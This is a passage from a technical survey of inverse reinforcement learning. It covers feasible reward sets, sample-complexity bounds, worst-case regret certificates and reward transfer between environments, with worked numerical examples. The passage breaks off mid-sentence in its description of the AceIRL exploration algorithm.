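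Researchers have not agreed on a single measure. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, compare rewards generated from the same V and ζ by how much they change the value of a policy, averaged over the states the policy visits. They construct pairs of problems at distance 0 under Lindner and colleagues' measure but distance 1 under their own. The older measure can miss these differences because it does not properly account for errors in the estimated transitions.

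### How much data the set requires

In the simplest setting, the learner can query a simulator for the outcome of any action in any state and can ask an expert about any state. Lindner and colleagues showed that sampling every state, action and step equally often meets their criterion with about H⁵SA/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The error in total reward is ε, for rewards between 0 and 1. Their exploration algorithm, AceIRL, matches this sample count in the worst case without a simulator.

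Metelli and colleagues proved a lower bound for the stronger criterion. Even if the learner has a simulator and already knows the demonstrator's policy, some environments require at least a constant times

H³SA × (S + log(1/δ)) / ε²

samples, where ε is now the error in each entry of the reward. Uniform sampling matches this up to logarithmic factors, so no cleverer choice of samples could do much better in the worst case. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, H³ becomes H².

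The extra factor of S comes from covering all rewards at once. In the hard environments, the demonstrator's action leads to each of many next states with equal probability, and every other action makes some of those states slightly more likely and others slightly less. The number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the number of states. Each pattern gives a noticeably different feasible set, so the learner has to identify the pattern. For a reward fixed in advance, it would only need to estimate one average.

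An error of ε in each entry can become an error of 2Hε in total reward, so reaching a given accuracy in total reward requires about 4H² times Metelli and colleagues' sample count. Their H³ then becomes H⁵, which matches the power of H in the earlier result, but the extra factor of S remains.

With a fixed dataset, accuracy also depends on which policy collected the data. Zhao and colleagues studied trajectories collected under any policy, with labels showing what the expert would do in each state. They measure coverage by a number C, based on the ratio of how often the policy we want to evaluate visits each state-action pair to how often the data-collecting policy does. If the evaluated policy visits a pair 50% of the time and the data-collecting policy visits it 5% of the time, that pair's ratio is 10. If the data-collecting policy never visits that pair, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee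 no longer holds.

Zhao and colleagues' algorithm needs about H⁴S²C/ε² trajectories to cover every choice of V and ζ. When the expert's choices are random, the algorithm also needs a number of samples that grows with 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest probability of any action the expert takes. For example, it takes 59 observations to have a 95% chance of seeing an action that has a 5% probability. They also proved a lower bound of H²SC × min(S, A)/ε². This matches the upper bound, apart from the power of H and logarithmic factors, when there are at least as many actions as states.

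The algorithm is designed to underestimate rewards and to subtract more from them where there is less data. Estimation error then can't make a policy look better than it is. If the estimated reward lowers the value of the truly best policy by at most ε, and the robot finds a policy within ε′ of the best under the estimate, that policy's regret under the matching true reward is at most ε + ε′. This protects against sampling error but not ambiguity, since we still don't know the demonstrator's V and ζ.

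### What data can establish about unvisited states

If the recordings never show what an action does, no number of them will determine the feasible set exactly. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) instead estimate two sets for a deterministic expert. The inner set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal whatever the unseen actions do, and the outer set contains those that make the expert optimal for at least one possible effect of those actions. The true feasible set always lies between the two, and they proved that no tighter inner or outer set can be learned from the same kind of data.

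Suppose the hall has two doors. The recordings show the person taking the left door, which leads to the kitchen, and never the right door. Consider rewards under which the left door itself is worth 0 and the best activities are worth 0.9 in the kitchen, 1 in the study and 0.2 in the bedroom. The right door could lead to any of these rooms.

| Reward for taking the right door | Possible total via the right door | Total via the left door | Does the reward fit the person's choice? |
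|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 to 0.8 | 0.9 | Yes, wherever the door leads |
| 0 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.9 | Only if it does not lead to the study |
| 0.8 | 1 to 1.8 | 0.9 | No, wherever the door leads |

We can therefore tell from the data whether some rewards are feasible, but for others we can't. With finite samples, even the transition probabilities that we did observe are uncertain. Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm PIRLO considers every transition model within a margin of error and adjusts both sets so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the inner set contains only feasible rewards and the outer set contains all of them. If the expert is optimal, the outer set is thus a confidence set over rewards. PIRLO can check in polynomial time whether a given reward belongs to either set, so it can also test rewards that other algorithms produce.

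This safety requires more data. The number of trajectories needed from the recorded policy includes a term proportional to H⁶/(ρε²), where ρ is the smallest probability with which that policy visits any state-action pair on the expert's path. If the rarest of these pairs appears in 1% of trajectories, this term is 100 times larger than if every pair appeared in every trajectory. The number of expert trajectories needed does not depend on ε, because one visit to a state shows what a deterministic expert does there. If a state has a 1% chance of appearing in each expert trajectory, 298 trajectories give a 95% chance of seeing it.

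Lazzati and colleagues proved that when the data contain only recordings of the expert, every reward in the inner set must give the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action in the same state. An unseen action might lead to exactly the same place as the expert's, so we can be sure it is no better only if its immediate reward is no higher. These rewards favour copying the expert step by step and cannot describe someone who gives up reward now for more later.

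Data about other actions removes this restriction. If we learn that the right door leads to the bedroom, the reward for taking it could be 0.5, higher than the reward for the left door. The total would still be only 0.7, so the person would be right to go left. A robot therefore benefits from seeing what happens when someone takes actions that the expert avoids.

### From membership to degree of fit

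In large environments the learner cannot visit every state. Ordinary reinforcement learning can still work if a small number of known features determine the transitions and rewards. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, showed that even with this structure, estimating the feasible set takes a number of questions to the expert that grows with the number of states, unless we already know the expert's policy.

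*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) shows why with a short proof. Suppose a person can accept or decline coffee in 1,000 equally likely situations. Coffee has the same reward θ, between −1 and 1, in all of them, and declining has a reward of 0. If the person always accepts, θ can be anything from 0 to 1, but if they decline just once, their choices are optimal only if θ = 0. A learner that has seen the person accept in 999 situations still can't determine which set is correct, because the person might decline in the last one.

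But if θ = 1, declining once in 1,000 situations lowers the person's expected reward by only 0.001. That loss is enough to exclude θ = 1 from the exact feasible set. Lazzati and colleagues instead score each reward by the demonstrator's regret under it, which they call the reward's (non)compatibility. A score of 0 means the reward is feasible, and a small score means the behaviour is nearly optimal under it.

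In one example, a person chooses a muffin over cake or soup. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup has a score of 0.01. Lowering the muffin's value to 0 raises the score to 1. Neither reward is feasible, but the first is much closer to explaining the choice. Swapping the cake and soup values in the first reward leaves the score at 0.01 but makes soup the best choice. The score therefore measures how well a reward fits the observed choice, but it does not reduce the ambiguity about other choices.

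The CATY-IRL algorithm calculates the score by subtracting the demonstrator's value from the best possible value. It estimates the demonstrator's value by averaging the total reward over the recorded trajectories, and the best possible value by exploring the environment separately. It does not need to know what the demonstrator does in every state. In environments with d features, exploration takes about H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² trajectories, regardless of the number of states. In small environments without this structure, it takes H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε², which matches a lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

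If every estimated score is within ε of the true one, we can build a confidence set from all rewards with an estimated score of at most ε. This set includes every feasible reward, and the demonstrator's true regret is at most 2ε under any reward in it. Suppose ε = 0.2, the recorded trajectories earn 8.2 on average under some reward, and the best estimated total is 8.5. The estimated score is 0.3, so we discard the reward. If we assume that the demonstrator's regret is at most some tolerance instead of zero, we add that tolerance to the threshold.

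Even exact membership is less fragile with a positive tolerance. Lazzati and colleagues extend their negative result to demonstrators with regret of up to U, but when U is at least 1/S, the two sets in the coffee example differ by only about U/S, so the result matters only if we need accuracy that fine. The set is so hard to estimate largely because we assume the demonstrator never makes a mistake.

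CATY-IRL classifies the rewards it is given but does not list the whole set, which is infinite. To find the reward under which its policy does worst, a robot still needs a search method.

### Ellipsoids when the reward has a few weights

A search is easier when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as travel time and comfort, and only the weights are unknown. The confidence set can then be an ellipsoid around the estimated weights θ̂:

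(θ − θ̂)ᵀ M (θ − θ̂) ≤ ρ²

Here ρ sets the size of the ellipsoid, and the matrix M sets its shape. M is large in directions where a change in the weights would noticeably change the behaviour. Suppose M has the value 4 for travel time, 0.04 for comfort and no cross terms, and ρ² = 0.01. The weight on travel time is then within 0.05 of its estimate, and the weight on comfort within 0.5. If some change in the weights has no effect on behaviour, M is zero in that direction and the ellipsoid is unbounded there. More demonstrations in the same environment shrink the ellipsoid only in the directions where it is bounded.

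Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) proved in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* how quickly the finite directions shrink for a method that fits a soft-optimal demonstrator. The method chooses weights that make the model's average feature totals match those in the n recorded trajectories. The error in these averages falls as 1/√n. Near the best weights, the fitting loss curves upwards like a bowl, so the error in the weights is roughly proportional to the error in the averages. With M equal to the curvature of the loss there, the squared error in the weights falls as 1/n once n is large enough.

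The same 1/n rate applies to how much worse the fitted model predicts whole trajectories than the best model in the class. Earlier bounds on this loss fell only as 1/√n, so 100 times as much data reduced them by a factor of 10, while it reduces the new bound by a factor of 100. The ellipsoid's widths depend on the square root of the squared error, so they still shrink by a factor of 10. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also proved that no method can beat the 1/n rate, and that their bound's dependence on the number of features is the best possible, up to logarithmic factors, when actions have predictable outcomes and the behaviour model is correct.

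When outcomes are random, the method may need more data than necessary. A maximum-likelihood version might avoid this, but its loss is no longer convex and may be hard to minimise. It is still unknown whether any practical algorithm achieves the best rate in this case.

The theorem assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction, so no two sets of weights produce the same behaviour. The fast rate therefore describes sampling error after the choice of features has removed the ambiguity. The bound also contains unspecified constants, so it gives the rate at which an ellipsoid can shrink but not a ready-made 95% region.

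If the demonstrator does not choose as the model assumes, the guarantee still holds, but for the weights that best fit the behaviour, which may differ from the demonstrator's own. As data accumulate, the ellipsoid shrinks around the best-fitting weights and may eventually exclude the true ones.

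## What it means to be near-optimal under every reward, and when such a policy exists

A policy is uniformly near-optimal if its regret is at most ε under every reward in a given set:

the largest regret of π under any r in the set ≤ ε

Regret is measured in the environment where the policy will act, which may differ from the demonstrator's. If the true reward is in the set, the policy's true regret cannot exceed this maximum. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use the same worst case to judge methods that learn rewards from any kind of feedback. They observe that most existing methods plan with an arbitrary reward from the set and do not estimate how much the resulting policy could lose.

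If the set is a 95% confidence set, the guarantee holds with 95% probability for all policies at once, so we can compare thousands of policies against the same set and keep the one with the lowest maximum without weakening the guarantee.

Every reward has an optimal policy, but it is harder to find one policy that is near-optimal under every reward consistent with the demonstrations. A policy that is near-optimal under one recovered reward may do badly under another. Suppose a robot has seen a person choose A over B and must now serve B or C. It might infer rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 for A, B and C, under which serving B has zero regret. But if the true rewards are 1, 0 and 1, which also fit the person's choice, serving B has a regret of 1.

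Doing at least as well as the demonstrator is also a different goal. If the demonstrator falls 0.3 short of the best policy, a robot that matches them may too. And when A has run out, the robot has no record of the demonstrator's behaviour to match in the new situation.

### Certifying a policy where the demonstrator acted

In the source environment, an optimal demonstrator's policy has zero regret under every feasible reward by definition, so a uniformly near-optimal policy always exists there. But the robot may have only an estimate of that policy, or we may want it to use one that is easier to run, so we need to know how much regret a different policy could have.

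Let d_E and d_π be the occupancy measures of the demonstrator and of the other policy. Under any feasible reward the demonstrator achieves the largest possible value, so the other policy's regret is the demonstrator's value minus its own:

regret of π under r = the sum over all s and a of (d_E(s, a) − d_π(s, a)) × r(s, a)

This regret and the conditions that make a reward feasible are both linear in r, so a linear program can find the feasible reward with the largest regret. With 10 states and 4 actions, the program has 50 unknowns: the 40 rewards and the 10 upper bounds v(s) from the feasibility test. The solver returns the worst-case regret and a reward that produces it, so a designer can check whether that reward is plausible.

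Suppose a person always takes A when offered A and B, and a robot serves A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. Let a and b be the rewards for A and B. The program maximises 0.1 × (a − b) subject to a ≥ b, and the maximum is 0.1, at a = 1 and b = 0.

For rewards between 0 and 1, there is also a bound that needs no solver. The demonstrator's lead is largest when the reward is 1 wherever the demonstrator has the higher occupancy and 0 wherever the other policy does. Since both occupancy measures sum to 1, the excess on each side is the same, and it equals half the L1 distance between them:

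worst-case regret ≤ ½ × the sum over all s and a of |d_E(s, a) − d_π(s, a)|

In the example this gives ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, which matches the linear program. The bound can also be higher than the actual worst-case regret, because the reward that would attain it may not be feasible. If an optimal person takes A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, every feasible reward has a = b. A robot that always serves A then has zero regret, but the bound gives 0.2.

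The worst-case regret has a lower bound too. The demonstrator is always optimal under a reward of 1 on every state-action pair it visits and 0 elsewhere, so this reward is always consistent with the demonstrations. A policy's regret under this reward is the share of its occupancy on pairs the demonstrator never visits. If that share is 5%, the worst-case regret is at least 0.05, however good those actions are under the true reward. So in the source environment, a policy with low regret under every consistent reward must rarely visit pairs the demonstrator never visits.

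If the demonstrator may have a regret of up to t, we can split the policy's regret into two parts:

regret of π = the demonstrator's regret + (the demonstrator's value − the value of π)

The first part is at most t, and half the L1 distance still bounds the second, so a tolerance of t adds at most t to the regret bound. With t = 0.05 and half the L1 distance equal to 0.1, the regret is at most 0.15 under every reward in the set. The same reasoning covers sampling error. Under every reward in the confidence set built from estimated compatibility scores, the demonstrator's regret is at most twice the estimation error, which replaces t in the bound.

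### Matching features without finding the reward

To use the L1 bound, the robot has to match the demonstrator on every state-action pair. Abbeel and Ng showed in 2004 that matching the demonstrator's feature totals is enough if the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, such as speed or distance from the car ahead. A policy's feature totals are the expected discounted sums of each feature over time. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1. If the Euclidean distance between two policies' feature totals is at most ε, their values differ by at most ε under every allowed set of weights.

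For example, suppose the features are travel time and the number of stop signs, and two streets are identical in both. A robot that takes one street while the demonstrator takes the other may have a very different occupancy measure but the same feature totals, so its value equals the demonstrator's for any weights. This relies on the features covering everything the person cares about. If the true reward differs slightly from the best weighted sum in each state, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest difference.

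Their algorithm builds up a collection of policies, starting from an arbitrary one:

- Find the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy in the collection by the largest margin.
- If the margin is at most ε, stop.
- Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the collection and repeat.

At the end, the robot picks one of the policies at random and follows it from start to finish. The probabilities bring the average feature totals as close as possible to the demonstrator's.

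The weights in each round are only a temporary guess at the reward, and the guarantee depends only on matching the feature totals. To estimate these well enough with probability 1 − δ, it is sufficient to have

2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

demonstrated trajectories. Values here are discounted totals without the factor 1 − γ, so with γ = 0.9 they can be as large as 10. With 10 features, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 48,000 trajectories.

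If the demonstrator is optimal, this is a uniform guarantee, because the value gap is at most ε whichever allowed weights are correct. If the demonstrator is poor, the robot will be poor too. In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, removed this limitation for cases where we know whether each feature is good or bad. They define the features so that more of each is better, which makes all the weights non-negative, and the weights sum to 1. The robot then plays a zero-sum game against an adversary who chooses the weights:

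game value = the maximum over policies of the minimum over weights of (the policy's value − the demonstrator's value)

The game value is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it stays the same if the adversary has to choose the reward weights first. The robot can then respond with the best policy for those weights, which does at least as well as the demonstrator.

The game value can also be positive. Suppose a demonstrator scores 0.6 on safety and 0.5 on speed, and another policy scores 0.7 on both. The adversary does best by putting all the weight on safety, but the policy still leads by 0.1, so it beats the demonstrator under every allowed set of weights.

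If the game value v is positive, no allowed weights make the demonstrator optimal, so assuming optimality would leave the feasible set within this class of rewards empty. If we instead assume that the demonstrator's regret is at most t, then t must be at least v. The robot's policy does better than the demonstrator by at least v, so its regret is at most t − v, plus any error from the algorithm.

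Syed and Schapire's algorithm starts with equal weights. In each round it computes the best policy for the current weights, then reduces the weights on features where that policy does well compared with the demonstrator. The robot's final policy is a random mixture of the policies from every round. The number of rounds grows with log k, compared with k log k in Abbeel and Ng's analysis. Without a demonstrator, the same algorithm finds the policy with the highest guaranteed value. That policy may still have high regret, because under some weights it can fall far short of the best policy for those weights.

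### When the environment changes

The linear program works because we know the demonstrator's policy is best under every feasible reward. In a changed environment, the best policy may change with r, so the regret is no longer linear in r but convex. Maximising it is generally computationally hard, as Lazzati and Metelli note in their work on reward centroids. We could take one alternative policy at a time and use a linear program to find the reward under which it outperforms π by the largest margin. The largest margin across all alternative policies is the worst-case regret. With 10 states and 4 actions, however, this could take more than a million linear programs.

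Comparing two fixed policies is still efficient with tolerances. In their paper on robustness, Lazzati and Metelli simulated a five-step drive on a three-lane road where a person, Alice, assigns a value to each of three kinds of object. The learner had six pieces of feedback from Alice, a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons, and had to estimate how much she preferred always steering right to always steering left. Her true preference was 0.39 in favour of right, but the rewards that fitted the feedback gave values from −0.62 to 1.02, so the feedback did not determine which policy was better. Always steering right could have a regret of at least 0.62, and always steering left a regret of at least 1.02.

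In the drinks example, a robot that has seen only A taken over B could have a regret of 1 whether it serves B or C. Serving each half the time reduces the worst-case regret to 0.5, and no policy does better. So no uniformly near-optimal policy exists for any ε below 0.5.

Now suppose the robot also sees the person take C when offered A and C. If the person chooses optimally, c ≥ a and a ≥ b, so c ≥ b, and serving C has zero regret under every reward consistent with these choices. If the person may lose up to 0.1 on each choice, b could exceed a by 0.1 and a could exceed c by 0.1. Serving C then has a regret of at most 0.2. It is exactly 0.2 when, for example, the rewards for A, B and C are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3.

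| What the robot has seen | Worst regret of serving B | Worst regret of serving C |
|---|---|---|
| A taken over B, optimal | 1 | 1 |
| A taken over B and C taken over A, both optimal | 1 | 0 |
| The same two choices, with a tolerance of 0.1 on each | 1 | 0.2 |

The robot never saw the person choose between B and C, and it still knows very little about the rewards. All three drinks could be worth 0.5, or C could be worth 1 and the others 0. It can certify C because the two choices it saw together imply that C is worth at least as much as B.

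Linear programming duality turns this into a general rule. Each optimal demonstration shows that the demonstrator's occupancy measure minus any alternative in the source environment has non-negative value. A policy has zero regret under every feasible reward exactly when, for every rival policy, its occupancy measure minus the rival's is a sum of these demonstrated differences, each multiplied by a non-negative number. In the drinks example, C minus B equals (C minus A) plus (A minus B), so both multipliers are 1.

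Tolerances add up with the same multipliers, so a demonstration is much weaker evidence when the relevant choice rarely comes up in it. Suppose the choice between A and C came up on only one occasion in ten, and the person's average loss over all ten was at most 0.1. The person could then lose as much as 1 each time the choice came up, so the multiplier on this demonstration is 10 and the certificate for C no longer rules anything out.

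If the environment changes only slightly, copying the demonstrator is still nearly optimal under every feasible reward. Suppose that, for each state and action, half the sum of the absolute changes in the transition probabilities is at most δ, and that the starting states stay the same. For rewards between 0 and 1, the value of any policy then changes by at most γδ/(1 − γ). The best policy could gain this much and the copied policy could lose it, so

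worst-case regret of copying an optimal demonstrator ≤ 2γδ/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.002, the regret is at most 0.036. With δ = 0.1, the bound is 1.8, which is too large to be informative. Removing an option is a large change, like the one in the second case.

### When a learned reward transfers

In 2021, Metelli and colleagues gave a condition for transferring learned rewards from a source environment to a target. The policy that the demonstrator would follow in the target must be optimal there under every reward that explains the demonstrator's behavior in the source. This amounts to assuming that some policy has zero regret in the target under every reward in the feasible set. The condition fails after the first choice of drink and holds after the second. Metelli and colleagues consider it unavoidable in their setting, where the penalties for actions the demonstrator avoids are unknown.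 They mention that it could be avoided by watching the demonstrator in several environments, or by assuming that the demonstrator chooses better actions more often according to a known rule.

Even when the condition holds, a policy that is optimal for one feasible reward can do badly under another. After the robot has seen both choices of drink, a reward of 0.5 for every drink is still feasible. A robot that plans with this reward has no reason to prefer C to B, and serving B could give 1 less reward than serving C. The robot needs to plan with a reward that is strictly higher for the better drink, such as 0 for B, 0.5 for A and 1 for C, or search directly for a policy that does well under all the feasible rewards.

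Metelli and colleagues' experiments show how much the choice of reward matters. On 200 randomly generated environments, they compared picking a feasible reward at random with three standard selection rules. Random selection improved with more data, but more slowly than the others. Another test used a 3 × 3 grid with an obstacle in the middle that bounced the agent back 80% of the time in the source environment and between 0% and 80% of the time in the target environments. A cloned policy did worse as the target became less like the source. A reward chosen to maximise the smallest gap between the expert's action and the alternatives led to an optimal policy in each target. The true rewards depended only on the state, and the tests measured how well one selected reward transferred, so they are weaker evidence about the worst reward in the feasible set.

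*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives more pessimistic results. It shows that a wide class of behaviour models cannot guarantee that the learned reward has the same optimal policies as the true one after the transition probabilities change. Any behaviour model that leaves potential shaping undetermined also lacks this guarantee after even a tiny change in the discount factor. For example, if the discount factor changes from 0.9 to 0.901, shaping no longer cancels along a path, and each step leaves behind 0.001 times the potential of the next state. If that potential is 1,000, the leftover is 1 per step, enough to change the best policy.

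This is consistent with the bound for small changes. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the potential that separates two of them is at most 10 in size when γ = 0.9, and the remaining difference is at most 0.01 per step. The optimal policy may still change, but the new one is only slightly better, so the old one remains near-optimal.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) goes further and shows that when rewards also depend on the next state, the learned reward can be essentially unconstrained in the target. Suppose a bus goes to the park or the market with equal probability in the source. Behaviour there depends only on the average reward of the two trips, so a reward of 100 for the park and −99 for the market fits as well as 0.5 for each. If the bus always goes to the park in the target, the reward for that trip could be any number. This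 particular ambiguity does not arise here, because rewards depend only on the state and action.

#### Demonstrators in several environments

With soft-optimal demonstrators, two environments can be enough to identify the reward up to a constant. Each demonstrator's policy gives a formula for the reward in which the only unknowns are the values V(s), one number per state. If both demonstrators have the same reward, the two formulas must agree for every state and action, which gives a system of linear equations in 2S unknowns, where S is the number of states. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix of this system has rank 2S − 1. In all 100 pairs of randomly generated environments they tested, each with 18 states and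 5 actions, the rank was 35, the largest possible. Two demonstrators in the same environment can also be enough if one is more patient than the other.

Identifying the reward up to a constant is sufficient for transfer, because the robot can then plan with it in any environment, but it is not necessary. Rolland and colleagues showed that no number of demonstrators is enough to identify the reward if part of the state, such as the weather, evolves independently of everything the agent does. An extra reward for sunshine adds the same amount to every policy's value, so it never affects behaviour. The robot can therefore plan without including it, as long as the weather stays outside the robot's control.

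They also gave an exact test, again based on comparing matrix ranks, for transfer to a particular target. Every reward that fits the demonstrators leads to an optimal policy in the target if and only if observing another demonstrator there would not narrow the set of rewards further. A soft-optimal agent has only one optimal policy for each reward, so when this condition holds, all the remaining rewards have the same optimal policy in the target. This is uniform near-optimality with ε = 0, although optimality here includes the bonus for acting unpredictably.

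In some of the experiments, identification fails but transfer works. In a grid with 400 states and a random wind, demonstrations under four wind distributions narrowed the reward as far as demonstrations under any number of distributions could. The recovered reward still differed from the true one, but a policy trained on it under a new wind distribution was optimal. In a model of a company deciding how much to invest, the matrix had rank 552, short of the 799 needed for identification. The demonstrators faced productivity shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04. The test for transfer still held when the size rose to 0.6, and the learned reward correctly predicted the company's behaviour.

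#### Transfer with approximate data

The rank tests assume that we know the demonstrators' policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a reward can pass them, fit the data almost perfectly and still be the opposite of the true one. In their example, the true reward is 0 in the first of two states and 1 in the second. The agent's actions have no effect on where it goes next in one source environment and a tiny effect in the other, which is enough to satisfy the rank condition. The demonstrators act almost at random in both, so a reward of −1 in the second state explains their behaviour nearly as well as the true reward.

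In their target environment, an agent in the first state always moves to the second, where it can choose to stay or go back. If we ignore the bonus for randomness and start in either state with equal probability, the best policy stays in the second state and has a value of 0.95. An agent that plans with the reversed reward goes back whenever it can, and its value is only 0.5.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replaced the yes-or-no rank condition with a measure of how different the two source environments are. Each demonstrator leaves a flat surface of possible rewards, which differ by potential shaping in that demonstrator's environment. Imperfect data thicken each surface into a slab. If the surfaces cross at a wide angle, the slabs overlap in a small region. If they are almost parallel, the overlap is long and thin, and can contain rewards far from the true one. The relevant angle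 θ is the second principal angle between the surfaces, because the first is always zero: both surfaces contain the constant rewards. If both demonstrators have a regret of at most ε̂ under the recovered reward, then the regret of planning with it in any environment is at most

ε̂ / (C × sin²(θ/2))

where C depends on the environment and the behaviour model. Reducing the angle from 60° to 6° makes this bound about 91 times larger.

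In the experiments, two demonstrators crossed a grid with the wind blowing north for one and east for the other. A stronger wind made the environments more different and increased the angle. The learned rewards then transferred better to a south wind and to a grid with rearranged actions.

The constants in the theorem are too large for it to be a practical certificate. With the usual entropy bonus, the bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the planning horizon. For rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9 and a bonus weight of 1, this factor alone is e²⁰, or about 485 million. A different bonus for randomness avoids the exponential growth, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say the constants still tend to be large. They do not know whether the bounds are tight.

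They also proved that a reward learned from a single demonstrator transfers approximately to environments close enough to the source, even though one demonstrator cannot identify an unrestricted reward up to a constant. They had shown earlier that exact transfer to every environment in a neighbourhood, however small, requires identifying the reward up to a constant. Whether we need to identify the reward therefore depends on how many target environments we have and how much regret we can accept. Some environments are much more informative than others, so Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the number of demonstrations required by choosing where to collect them.

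When the target is known in advance, the robot can also take it into account while learning the reward. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this with a soft-optimal expert. The sequential method estimates the reward from the source data, then solves the target problem as if that estimate were exact. The coupled method solves the Bellman equations of both environments together. The two methods give the same answer with unlimited data. With limited data, an error in solving the source equation passes directly into the sequential method's answer, but its first-order effect cancels in the coupled method. Halving a small source error therefore roughly halves its effect on the sequential method and quarters its effect on the coupled one. Other sampling errors remain in both, and the analysis requires the source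 data to cover the states and actions that matter in the target. Hao and colleagues confirmed the predicted advantage in a simulator of sepsis treatment.

Hao and colleagues call the coupled method "minimax" because of how it solves the equations, but it does not protect against the worst reward in the feasible set. To get a single reward, they fix its average in each state under a chosen reference policy. In the house with the kitchen and the study, the choice of averages can select either the original reward or the shaped one, and these rewards lead to different plans once someone locks the kitchen. The coupled method would estimate either reward more accurately, but the demonstrations don't determine which one to use.

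## Which policies to keep as demonstrations accumulate

As a robot sees more demonstrations, fewer rewards explain all of them, and the robot can update which policies it still considers. It could keep either of two sets, which are easy to confuse. Both are defined for a fixed environment where the robot will act and a fixed small number ε.

- A policy is plausibly optimal if its regret is at most ε under at least one remaining reward.
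- A policy is uniformly near-optimal if its regret is at most ε under every remaining reward.

### One set shrinks and the other grows

Suppose a new demonstration rules out some rewards. This may remove some plausibly optimal policies, but it can't add any, because a policy with low regret under one of the remaining rewards was already plausibly optimal. It may also make more policies uniformly near-optimal, and the policies that already were will remain so, because they still have low regret under every remaining reward.

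The table shows this for the robot that has to serve drink B with probability p and drink C otherwise. We set ε = 0.1 and assume that the person's rewards for B and C differ by at least 0.3.

| What the robot has seen | Plausibly optimal | Uniformly near-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| The person takes A over B | p ≤ 1/3 or p ≥ 2/3 | none |
| The person also takes C over A | p ≤ 1/3 | p ≤ 0.1 |
| A friend with the same tastes also takes B over C, and loses at most 0.5 by it | p ≤ 1/3 | p ≤ 0.2 |

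The second choice rules out every reward under which B is better than C. The friend's choice limits how much better C can be than B, so the robot can serve B more often and remain near-optimal.

If the true reward is still among those consistent with the demonstrations, its optimal policy is plausibly optimal, so the robot can safely ignore every policy that isn't. But a plausibly optimal policy may still do badly. After the first observation, for example, serving C is plausibly optimal but could have a regret of 1. A uniformly near-optimal policy is safe to use, but there may not be one yet.

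The argument requires each set of rewards to lie inside the previous one. This can fail if we recompute the confidence set from scratch each round, because a reward excluded earlier may fit the new estimates. We can fix this by keeping only the rewards that belong to every confidence set so far, as long as the stated probability holds for all rounds simultaneously. The margins that Lindner and colleagues derive from estimation errors meet this condition.

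If the behaviour model is wrong, new evidence may rule out every reward. Then no policy is plausibly optimal, but every policy is uniformly near-optimal, because no reward remains under which it could fail. A robot should therefore check that at least one reward remains before it relies on the set of uniformly near-optimal policies.

### Constant rewards keep every policy plausible

If we assume an optimal demonstrator, no demonstration can rule out constant rewards. Every policy has zero regret under a constant reward, so the set of plausibly optimal policies contains every policy, however much data we collect. Without the assumption that the rewards for B and C differ by at least 0.3, the middle column of the table would allow every p from 0 to 1 in all three rows.

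Removing only the exactly constant rewards doesn't help. If all the entries of a reward lie within ε of each other, no policy can have a regret above ε, so this reward also makes every policy plausible. Some of these rewards always remain in the set, because scaling a feasible reward by a small positive number gives another feasible reward. We have to require a minimum difference somewhere, as in the table, or use a behaviour model that excludes constant rewards.

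Constant rewards cause problems only when we use the first set to narrow the search. We do this either to decide what to explore or, when ε = 0, to list the nondominated policies that some methods for computing minimax regret use.

### Exploring with AceIRL

AceIRL, the exploration algorithm of Lindner and colleagues, uses a set of retained policies to decide where to collect data. The agent starts without knowing the environment or the expert's policy. It explores in rounds, each with a fixed number of episodes, and in every state it visits it sees where its own action leads and what the expert would do there. Each round has four steps:

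- Choose an exploration policy.
- Follow it for the set number of episodes and update the estimated transition probabilities and expert policy.
- Select one reward from the estimated feasible set, using any inverse reinforcement learning method.
- Recompute the error, update the retained policies, and stop if the error is small enough.

To bound the error, AceIRL adds up the statistical margins between matching rewards along the agent's path. With H steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound at step h is

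E(s, a) = the smaller of H − h and [the margin for (s, a) + the expected value of the largest E in the next state]

An action's bound is its margin plus the expected largest bound at the next state, computed with the estimated transition probabilities. For example, if an action has a margin of 0.3 and leads with equal probability to two states whose largest bounds are 0.2 and 0.6, its bound is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. This formula has the same form as a Bellman equation with the margin in place of the reward, so a standard planning algorithm can find the policy that encounters the most uncertainty. AceIRL Greedy, the simple version of the algorithm, explores with that policy.

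The full version makes two changes. First, it predicts how much each exploration policy would reduce the margins. A margin is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of samples, so 1,000 new samples reduce it by about 29% when we already have 1,000, but by only about 5% when we already have 10,000. The greedy version doesn't account for this, so it can use a whole round on a state that needed only a few more visits.

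Second, the full version counts uncertainty only along the paths of retained policies. It keeps every policy that satisfies

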